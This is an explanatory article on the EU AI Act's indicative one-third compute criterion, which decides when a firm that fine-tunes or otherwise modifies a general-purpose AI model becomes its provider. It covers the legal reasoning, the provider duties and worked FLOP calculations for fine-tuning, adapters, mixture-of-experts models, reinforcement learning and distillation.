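# When fine-tuning makes you a provider: the EU AI Act's one-third compute criterion

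## What the rule decides and where it comes from

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Many other companies modify these models. Suppose a software firm in Ghent downloads an open-weight language model, meaning one whose developer has published it for anyone to run and alter. The firm trains the model further on several years of insurance correspondence and sells the result to European insurers under its own name. It needs to know whether the law treats it as a user of someone else's model or as the provider of a new one, with a provider's paperwork and exposure to fines.

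The Act does not settle when a firm that modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes a provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gave a working answer in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* ("the Guidelines"). Under the one-third criterion, which is indicative, the firm becomes a provider if it used more than a third as much computation to modify the model as the original developer used to train it.

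### The terms

A model here is a large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. A language model typically has billions of them. Developers give a model its general abilities in pre-training, a long run over a very large body of data. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from the trained parameters and adjusts them for a particular purpose. The Commission treats fine-tuning as one of several ways to modify a model.

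The "compute" of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) it uses. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten. 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and 10²⁵ is a hundred times as much. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For text, an example is a token, which is a word or part of one.

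A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because nobody can list all those tasks, the European Commission uses an indicative criterion: the model was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes about that much compute. But a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it meets the criterion.

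A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for a fee or free.

### The gap in the Act

A downstream modifier is someone who changes a general-purpose AI model and is neither its original provider nor acting for that provider. Two passages in the Act directly concern downstream modifiers. Both are recitals, which are numbered paragraphs of the preamble that help to interpret an EU law but create no duties of their own. Recital 97 states that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 limits a modifier's obligations to the modification itself. The modifier can, for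 example, add information about the change and the new training data to the existing documentation.

Recital 109 makes sense only if some of those who modify a model are providers. No article of the Act specifies which ones, and the Commission acknowledges this omission in the Guidelines.

The definition of a provider does not help much either. The Ghent firm clearly places a model on the market under its own name, but it is unclear whether the firm "develops" one. On a broad reading, anyone who fine-tunes a model for an afternoon develops a new one, and many small firms would have to produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. On a narrow reading, only those who pre-train a model develop it, and a company could retrain someone else's model almost completely without taking on any of these obligations.

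The Commission found a middle position in EU product law. Its notice known as the Blue Guide explains how to apply the family of product rules that includes the AI Act. Under the Blue Guide, a product that has undergone "important changes or overhauls" meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type may count as a new product. By implication, lesser changes leave it the same product. The Commission concludes that a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the modification brings "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

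The analogy supports drawing a line somewhere between a light adjustment and an overhaul, but the passage the Commission quotes gives no quantity that would help to place the line. The passage is also about what the change was meant to achieve, whereas compute measures how much work went into it. The Commission's case for compute is mostly practical. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but prefers it because it is a single number that developers can estimate without great difficulty.

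### From fixed figures to a ratio

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, first proposed fixed compute thresholds in a working document of 22 April 2025, the *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. It would presume that a modifier was a provider if the modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a model already in the systemic-risk class, a modifier would take on the heavier systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. (A separate rule, later dropped, added the modifier's compute to the original developer's.) Each figure was a third of a classification threshold. The AI Office was then proposing 10²² FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose AI models, and the Act set 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for systemic risk.

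In July the Commission kept the one-third threshold but changed the baseline to the training compute of the original model, the one the modifier started from. Fixed figures now apply only when the modifier can neither know nor estimate that compute. The Commission also softened the wording, from a presumption to an "indicative criterion".

The reason the Commission gives is arithmetical: the same modification costs more compute on a larger model. An approximation in the consultation draft makes this easy to check. For large models of the usual design, training compute is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters active in each pass through the model and D the number of training tokens. Take a fine-tuning dataset of 20 billion tokens and two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, all of them active:

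- On the smaller model, the modification costs 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well under the draft's line of 3 × 10²¹.
- On the larger model, the same data costs 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, well over it.

Under the draft, then, two firms could do the same thing with the same data and only the one with the bigger model would become a provider. A ratio removes the difference, because the model's size appears on both sides and cancels:

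(6 × P × D of the modification) ÷ (6 × P × D of the original training) = D of the modification ÷ D of the original training

If the original developers trained both models on 10 trillion tokens, the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning come to 0.2% of the original compute in either case. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore meets the one-third criterion only if the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission adds that the ratio should not discourage people from modifying small models, which have a lower threshold but also take less compute to modify.

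This argument is sound for differences in model size, but it doesn't account for differences in the amount of training data. One model with 7 billion parameters may have been pre-trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size. An identical fine-tuning run takes the same amount of compute on both, yet the threshold is ten times higher for the model trained on more text. The Commission discusses equal treatment only in terms of the number of parameters.

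The new test also raised the amount of compute that makes a fine-tuner a provider, by a great deal for most models. Part of the increase comes from a separate decision between April and July, when the Commission raised the compute level that indicates a general-purpose AI model from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP. It had concluded that some of its smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, did not represent the models the Act should cover.

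| Training compute of the original model | Consultation draft: modifier becomes a provider above | Guidelines: modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (systemic risk) | 3 × 10²¹ for the general duties, 3 × 10²⁴ for the systemic-risk duties | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |

The AI Office's April thresholds were lower, but it still thought few modifications would reach them. In July the Commission again expected few to qualify and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking", meant for a time when modifiers use more compute. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own correspondence uses far less compute than the threshold.

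Neither document gives much reason for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half. Both justify the threshold by the expectation that a model modified with this much compute will probably behave differently enough to matter to regulators and to the companies building on it. The passages that set the threshold cite no measurements of how much models change at a third of their original compute, or at any other fraction.

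The Commission also narrowed the rule's reach by dropping the AI Office's plan to apply the same fixed figures to original developers. Under that plan, a large enough update to a company's own model would have counted as a distinct model. Now, anything a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts is part of that model's lifecycle, and the one-third criterion applies only when someone else modifies the model.

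### Legal standing and enforcement

The Guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission accepts that every case needs its own assessment. But the Commission alone enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and it has stated that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines' interpretation. The one-third criterion should therefore predict well how the Commission will treat a modifier, though it would be a much less reliable guide if the Court interpreted the word "develops" differently. The Guidelines cover only the AI Act, so a firm below the threshold cannot use them to determine its position under other EU law, including liability law.

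The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore €15 million.

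The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects companies to have prepared already, including by checking their models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk. A modifier whose compute is near the one-third threshold would be wise to have its own calculation on file before it receives a request.

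### What is in force in December 2026

The document of 18 July 2025, C(2025) 5045, is technically the approval of a draft. The formally adopted version, C(2025) 7719, reportedly followed on 19 November 2025. The adopted version is the better source for paragraph numbers, because some cross-references in the July text are wrong. For example, the one-third criterion is in paragraph 63, but a later passage cites paragraph 60 for it.

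There is no clear sign that the Guidelines have been revised since then. In May 2026 the European Commission still listed them as published on 18 July 2025. One law firm refers to guidelines of "18 July 2026", but the year is probably a slip for 2025. The Commission has reserved the right to amend or withdraw the Guidelines in light of experience, technical change or a ruling by the Court.

The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation in force since 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate branch of the Act. It also made one change to the chapter on general-purpose AI models, which does not affect who counts as a provider. The Commission can no longer use an implementing act to make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, so a sentence in the Guidelines that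 describes this power is out of date. An unofficial guide to the amendments, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, records eleven changes and finds that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. The duties on providers had been in force for almost a year by then, so the position of modifiers appears unchanged.

The 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk is less settled. The Act empowers the Commission to adjust it as technology changes. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that a review of the compute threshold was among those priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April, experts and EU governments were pressing for an update and tens of models looked likely to pass the threshold within months,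 but the Commission had still not committed to changing it. The threshold seems not to have changed by early December.

A higher systemic-risk threshold would not change the one-third criterion, which depends on the original model's compute. It would raise the fallback figure for modifiers of systemic-risk models, which is a third of the threshold. It would also reduce the number of models that the Act presumes to carry systemic risk, and so the number of modifiers who could face the heavier duties.

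## Deciding whether a modifier has become the provider

A firm that changes someone else's model has four questions to answer. If the answer to any of them is no, the change does not make the firm the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission does not number these questions, but they follow from its Guidelines, and the early ones are usually the easiest to answer.

### Is the original a general-purpose AI model?

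The one-third criterion applies only to changes to a general-purpose AI model. Training compute and type of output usually determine whether a model is general-purpose. A narrow model can fail to qualify despite heavy training. The European Commission also accepts that, in exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

Someone who keeps training a narrow model until it can do many things has arguably developed a general-purpose model from scratch. The ordinary definition of a provider would then apply, regardless of the one-third compute criterion. The Guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't address this case.

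### Is the modifier independent of the original provider?

The criterion does not apply when the original developer retrains its own model or pays a contractor to do so. Work done by a modifier's contractor should likewise count as the modifier's own. If a firm hires a consultancy to fine-tune a model and then sells the result, the firm is the potential provider because it had the model developed.

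It is harder to tell who has modified a model when it is fine-tuned through an API, an interface through which a customer's software uses a model running on the developer's servers. Some developers let customers upload training examples this way. The developer trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the tuned version, but not to its weights. In a footnote to the Guidelines, the European Commission says that whether the customer or the developer is the modifier depends on the case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor. If control over the weights decides the matter, the developer is the modifier, because it holds them throughout. The tuned version is then part of the original model's lifecycle, and the customer has no duties as a model provider even if the tuning uses more than a third of the original compute.

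Other facts can point towards the customer, who chose the data, decided what the model should become and may sell it under its own name. The Act's definition of a provider includes a body that "has" a model developed. The European Commission accepts, in an FAQ from its AI Act Service Desk, that whoever runs the training may not control it contractually, economically or technically. The contract between customer and developer therefore matters too. A customer who downloads open weights and trains them on rented servers is very likely the modifier, because it controls the weights even though it doesn't own the hardware.

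### Is the modified model still general-purpose, and is it on the EU market?

Fine-tuning rarely takes away a model's generality. After training on insurance letters, the Ghent firm's model can probably still write code and summarise news articles, though a little less well. But a modifier might train a language model so heavily on one task that it can do nothing else competently. That would be a significant change in generality, but the result would no longer be a general-purpose model, so the modifier would not become the provider of one.

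A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Downloads, APIs, apps and copies on a customer's own servers all count, wherever the company is based. The European Commission also counts internal use if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that uses its fine-tuned model to assess claims would meet that description. One that uses it only to tidy up meeting notes probably would not be placing it on the market, unless the model has systemic risk, because recital 97 withholds the exception for internal use from those models. The Act also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research.

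Whether a firm is the provider can also depend on the original developer's terms. If the developer supplies a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its distribution and use in the EU, a firm that builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. This rule applies regardless of compute, so a firm that has changed nothing can become the provider, presumably of the whole model.

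### Does the change significantly alter the model?

A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third criterion is "indicative", so the ratio is evidence of a significant change but does not define one. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS calls significant change the "core materiality test" and the ratio an "indicative rule of thumb".

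The Commission's wording varies. In the Guidelines, it says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary. In its FAQ on the Guidelines, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than a third of the original training compute. Read alone, that sentence makes the compute ratio the only test. But later on the same page the Commission repeats that every case needs its own assessment, and the Service Desk's FAQ follows the Guidelines' wording.

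On the text of the Guidelines, a modifier can become a provider even below the one-third threshold. The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model significantly, but it never states that a smaller one will not. It also uses the phrase "indicative criterion" for the 10²³ FLOP test, where it expressly allows exceptions in both directions. Treating one-third as a strict minimum would make the words "significant change" redundant, although one could argue that the Commission would have written out the same exceptions for modifiers if it had wanted them. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, also treats compute as only one possible trigger. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), an article by compliance professionals, does the same, citing changes that need little compute but alter a model's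 behaviour and risks.

In practice, a firm that does ordinary fine-tuning well below the one-third threshold seems to face little legal risk, because the Commission would have to explain why it was pursuing a company that its own FAQ appears to exempt. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, so a borderline case would probably begin with questions. The legal risk is greater for a modifier who knows that a change that used little compute has given the model a dangerous new capability, because systemic risk is part of the legal standard.

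A modifier that exceeds the one-third threshold may also avoid becoming the provider, at least in principle. A long training run may fail to improve a model, or may only refresh knowledge it already had. The modifier would need to show that the model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk all stayed much the same, most obviously with test results from before and after the change. The Guidelines contain no procedure for rebutting the one-third criterion, so the modifier would make its own assessment and defend it if the AI Office asked. Few companies are likely to use that much compute on a model and then market it as essentially unchanged.

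Many businesses do not face this question because they do not train anything. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The company writes its own instructions for the model and connects the model to customers' documents, but does not change its parameters. It concluded that it was not a model provider, even though it sells the platform under a new name, but it keeps technical documentation anyway. Unique AI, a Swiss company that builds AI agents for banks and insurers, reached a similar conclusion after taking legal advice.

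Orrick suggests that a modifier below the threshold may still become the provider if it markets the model under its own name, an exception it draws from the Blue Guide. That would make the Ghent firm a provider however little training it had done. The exception is hard to reconcile with the Commission's "only if", and the Act's definition requires a provider to develop the model (or have it developed) as well as put its name on it. Orrick's advice that a firm making repeated changes should keep a running total is sounder, because the Commission does not specify whether several small modifications by the same firm add up.

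It is also unclear who is responsible for a change too small to make the modifier a provider. Orrick infers that the original provider is, and advises it to demand reports, audit rights and indemnities from its licensees. But the Commission defines a model's lifecycle by the work the provider does or commissions, which suggests that the original provider does not have to document other people's changes, and there may then be no one who does. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the remaining uncertainty to the Guidelines' failure to define an AI model clearly, and notes that some modified models may be unregulated as a result.

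### What the new provider has to do

For an ordinary model, the new provider documents only what it changed, both for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it used for the change. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

An open-source release removes some of these duties, provided the model has no systemic risk:

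| Duty | Ordinary model | Ordinary model, free and open-source release | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative (providers outside the EU) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

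The exemption depends on how the modifier releases its own version. A firm that takes an open model and sells a closed derivative does not qualify, even if the original licence permits the sale. To qualify, the modifier must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The modifier can't charge for access, limit the model to non-commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. The European Commission also considers a model monetised if people can use it only through the provider's own site and that site carries paid advertising. Optional paid support and proportionate safety restrictions are allowed.

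If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, because the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. The modifier then takes on the full set of duties. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

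The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion or learning that it will be met. For a planned training run, the notification could be due before training begins. The notification gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the modifier arrived at it.

When notifying the European Commission, the modifier can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The modifier bears the burden of proof, the duties apply while the Commission decides, and safeguards do not count as a reason to lift the classification. The most promising argument is probably that the original model is old. The Commission accepts that the bar for systemic risk rises as the most advanced models improve. Someone who modifies a model that only just passed 10²⁵ FLOP a few years ago may be able to show with benchmark results that even the improved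 version is well behind the most advanced models.

### Models first marketed before 2 August 2025

Original developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. This concession is broad because it covers a model throughout its lifecycle. The European Commission says in the Service Desk's FAQ that a version released now may still benefit if it comes from the same large pre-training run as a model marketed before the cut-off.

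It is less clear whether a downstream modifier benefits from the later deadline. A modified model that was itself on the market before the cut-off should qualify in its own right. The difficult case is a model modified after the cut-off from an original released before it. Just before the Guidelines came out, the law firm Simmons & Simmons urged the Commission in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) to extend the later deadline to these models. It argued that a modifier can't usefully document changes to a model whose documentation does not yet exist, and that it would be "farcical" to regulate a minor tweak while the original was still exempt.

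The Commission did not adopt the proposal in the Guidelines, and in November 2025 Endal and colleagues still listed the question as open. The safer reading is that the modifier does not get the extended deadline, because that deadline follows the lifecycle of a model, and the Commission counts only the original provider's own development as part of that lifecycle. A modifier who crosses the compute threshold is the provider of a model that first reached the market when the modifier released it. The firm's objection about minor tweaks is also much weaker now, since a minor tweak will rarely make anyone a provider. Its point about missing documentation still holds, but a modifier can describe its own training data and methods without the original developer's help.

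### Changing a high-risk system

Article 25 of the Act sets separate rules for when a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system. A system is a model together with the other components, such as a user interface, that make it usable. It is high-risk if it serves certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment. A company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so.

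Changing an AI system's purpose can make a company its provider, regardless of how much compute the company uses. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to rank job applicants from their CVs. The company writes a prompt template and trains nothing, so its modification compute is zero, but it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the purpose.

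Modifications to a system that is already high-risk are judged against its conformity assessment, the check that a provider must complete before marketing it. A modification is substantial if that assessment did not foresee it and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a tool to screen outside applicants for entry-level jobs. It then starts using the tool to judge employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. Schnurr thinks this is probably a substantial modification. Routine retraining on recent applications is less clear-cut, even if the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.

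The two routes can apply to the same company. If the Ghent firm's product set prices for individuals' life or health insurance, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, the firm could be the provider of a high-risk system even if its fine-tuning stayed far below the one-third threshold. Its duties would then cover the whole system and include a conformity assessment and registration in an EU database. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026). In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Schnurr found it uncertain whether an HR department that only summarises CVs with a general-purpose assistant has changed the assistant's purpose.

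## Counting the compute on both sides of the ratio

The European Commission explains how to estimate the compute on both sides of the one-third criterion in an annex to the Guidelines. The annex has worked examples for eight original models but none for modifications, so the modification figures that follow are illustrative calculations with no official standing.

### Training compute and cumulative training compute

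"Training compute" has two meanings in the annex. For a model without systemic risk, it covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it means cumulative training compute, which is broadly all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The cumulative count also applies when determining whether a model has systemic risk.

The Commission does not say whether a modifier should choose the definition based on the original model or the modified one. The original is the natural choice, because the modifier has to count both sides of the ratio in the same way. The Ghent firm, which starts from an ordinary open-weight model, would then count only parameter updates on both sides. A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model would use the cumulative count on both.

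| Compute spent on | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training weights that the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing that only diagnose the model | No |
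| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is data produced by an algorithm, often another model. If a firm generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10. The Commission excludes public synthetic data from the count because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Under that wording, a firm could lower its count by publishing the data it generated.

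A firm that buys a private synthetic dataset may not know how many samples the seller threw away. In the consultation draft, the AI Office would have let the firm use a reasonable estimate and document the method. The final annex no longer mentions this case, but its general tolerance for error probably allows the same approach.

The compute behind inherited weights counts toward the modified model's cumulative total but not toward the modification compute, which would otherwise exceed 100% of the original's compute for every fine-tuned model. The total can still matter to a modifier. Suppose the original took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modification took 3 × 10²⁴. The ratio is 37.5%, which indicates that the modifier is a provider, and the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP puts the modified model over the systemic-risk threshold that the original stayed under. The Commission dropped the draft's explicit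 rule about adding the two figures, but the annex seems to produce the same result for this modifier.

### Counting from the hardware

One method starts from the chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs):

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute in FLOP.
- N is the number of GPUs.
- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak performance of one GPU, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the GPUs achieved.

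Suppose the Ghent firm rents 64 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs for seven days. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for this chip, and the firm measures 40% utilisation. Seven days are 604,800 seconds, so:

C = 64 × 604,800 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²² FLOP

One of the annex's reference models, a language model with a billion parameters, took an estimated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If the firm had started from that model, its ratio would be about 2.4%. To reach one third, it would need about 152,000 GPU-hours, or 99 days on the same 64 chips.

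An invoice for rented GPUs is a poor substitute for this calculation because it includes idle time, evaluations and abandoned runs, none of which changed the released model's parameters. The calculation must also use the right peak performance for the number format. An H100 can do roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a firm trains in 8-bit and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but uses the 16-bit peak in the calculation, it will report about half its real compute.

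### Counting from the model and its data

The other method counts operations directly. Each training step consists of a forward pass, in which the model computes an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. For large dense language models, meaning those that use every parameter on every token, the total is approximately:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass.

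When a firm retrains all the weights of a dense model, P cancels and only the token counts matter. Another of the Commission's reference models has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A modifier would have to train it on more than 6 trillion additional tokens to exceed the one-third threshold. Every pass over the same text counts. For one reference model, the Commission counts 61 billion tokens used 164 times as about 10 trillion. If the Ghent firm has 2 billion tokens of correspondence and trains on them three times, D is 6 billion and the ratio is about 0.03%.

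The approximation ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The Commission considers this work negligible if the model's parameter count is well above a twelfth of that length in tokens. Any billion-parameter model meets this condition, even with texts of a million tokens. The condition looks like a mistake, because the 2020 scaling-laws paper that the Commission cites for the formula compares the length with the model's width, typically a few thousand, rather than its parameter count. A firm that trains on very long documents would do better to use the hardware method.

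The two methods can also give quite different answers for the same model. The Commission multiplied 370,000 GPU-hours by an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP for the one-billion-parameter model. By the token formula, that would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the annex's largest figure of 36 trillion. Perhaps utilisation was well below 50%, or the hours included other work. With 36 trillion tokens, the original compute would be about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and the Ghent firm's week of training would be 7% of it rather than 2.4%. That is still far below a third, but a modifier closer to the threshold should calculate the original compute both ways if it can.

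### Adapters

Many firms fine-tune with low-rank adapters, freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional parameters, often less than 1% of the total. P should still include all the model's parameters, because every token passes through the whole network, and so do the gradients used to update the adapter. The annex doesn't mention adapters, but its general rule multiplies the number of passes by all the operations in a full pass.

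What the firm saves is the step that calculates changes to the frozen weights, about two of the six operations. Its compute is therefore roughly 4 × P × D, with P the size of the whole model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter of 20 million parameters and a billion tokens:

- Counting only the adapter gives 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
- Counting the whole network gives about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 270 times as much.

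By this count, a firm using adapters reaches the one-third threshold when it trains on about half as many tokens as the original developer did. For simplicity, the firm can use the full formula instead. This overstates its compute by half, but that doesn't matter if the result is still well below one-third.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are not used for that token. In the draft, the AI Office defined P as the parameters active in each forward pass, which handled these models correctly. In the final annex, the Commission defines P as the total number of parameters but offers the formula only for "some dense" models. It gives no separate formula for mixture-of-experts models, but its general rule about operations per pass still implies counting only active parameters.

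The choice of P makes no difference if the modifier retrains the whole model and uses the same P on both sides, but it matters when the two figures come from different sources. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens and correctly reports 9 × 10²³ FLOP. A modifier then trains it on 600 billion tokens. Counting active parameters, the modification takes 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 4% of the original. Counting total parameters, it appears to take 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 40%, and the modifier would wrongly conclude that it had exceeded the one-third threshold.

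### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Generation can take more compute than the updates. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model generates 10¹² tokens and the firm trains on a tenth of them:

- The updates take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹¹ = 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.
- Generation needs only forward passes, so it takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.6 × 10²² FLOP.
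- Together they take about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP.

Under the cumulative definition, the firm clearly counts the total, assuming it keeps the generated text private. But an 8-billion-parameter model will usually fall under the narrower definition, where it is unclear whether the compute used to generate answers counts. One can argue that it doesn't, because the answers are just training data and producing data does not update anything, or that it does, because no update could happen without them. The first reading seems closer to the text, since the Commission mentions synthetic data only when discussing the cumulative count, but it did not write the annex with reinforcement learning in mind.

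The uncertainty doesn't matter for small projects. If the developer trained the original model on 18 trillion tokens, a firm that keeps a tenth of what it generates reaches the one-third threshold at 6 trillion trained tokens on the narrow count and at about 1.4 trillion on the wide count. The choice of count changes the result only for a firm between those two figures. There is a similar but smaller uncertainty about the scoring model, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train it but does not mention the compute used to run it.

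### Merging and distillation

Developers can also combine two models of the same design by averaging their weights. This takes only a few operations per parameter, so under the narrow definition merging two ordinary models would never come near a third, however different the result. Under the cumulative definition, the training behind both sets of weights counts towards the merged model. It is less clear that all the training behind the second set counts as modification compute, because the Commission addresses only the finished model's total. If the second model is itself a fine-tuned copy of the first, it is sensible to count only the fine-tuning, because counting its whole history would count the same pre-training twice.

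Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a parent model. The European Commission confirms in the Service Desk's FAQ that generating private data counts towards the cumulative total but that training the parent does not. Suppose a firm fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10¹¹ tokens that a 70-billion-parameter parent generated. The fine-tuning takes 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and generating the tokens takes another 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. On the narrow definition, the firm probably counts only the fine-tuning compute.

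The parent's training may have used thousands of times more compute than the student's, and the firm counts none of it, even though the student benefits. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and related ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. It recommends that regulators take this saving into account, but the Commission did not do so in its later Guidelines. Excluding the parent's compute keeps the count practical, since a firm rarely knows how much was used, but it makes a low ratio less informative about a distilled model than about one trained on ordinary text.

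### When the original's compute is unknown

A modifier can always measure its own compute, but it often has to find out the original developer's, and the law does not seem to guarantee access to that figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources in the technical documentation for authorities, which the AI Office can request, but not in the documentation that developers must give to companies building on their models. A developer that follows the Code of Practice's documentation form therefore probably doesn't have to give its customers the figure. Developers who qualify for the open-source exemption may not have to produce either document.

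In practice, many open models come with enough information for an estimate. Parameter and token counts are sufficient for a dense model, and the Commission itself worked from GPU-hours in published model cards, the fact sheets that accompany a release. A modifier that can make such an estimate has to use it instead of the fallback threshold, which can be far stricter:

| Original model | Its training compute | True third | Fallback threshold | How much stricter |
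|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| Ordinary | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² | 50 times |

The fallback threshold is a third of the lowest compute at which a model normally enters its class. The further the original model's compute lies above that level, the stricter the fallback is compared with a third of the actual figure. It would be too lenient for the rare general-purpose model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP. A medium-sized company can reach the fallback for ordinary general-purpose models, a third of 10²³ FLOP; the Ghent firm's 64 GPUs would pass it in about 15 days. Modifiers therefore have good reason to ask for the original model's actual training compute, but the stricter threshold doesn't affect a developer who withholds it.

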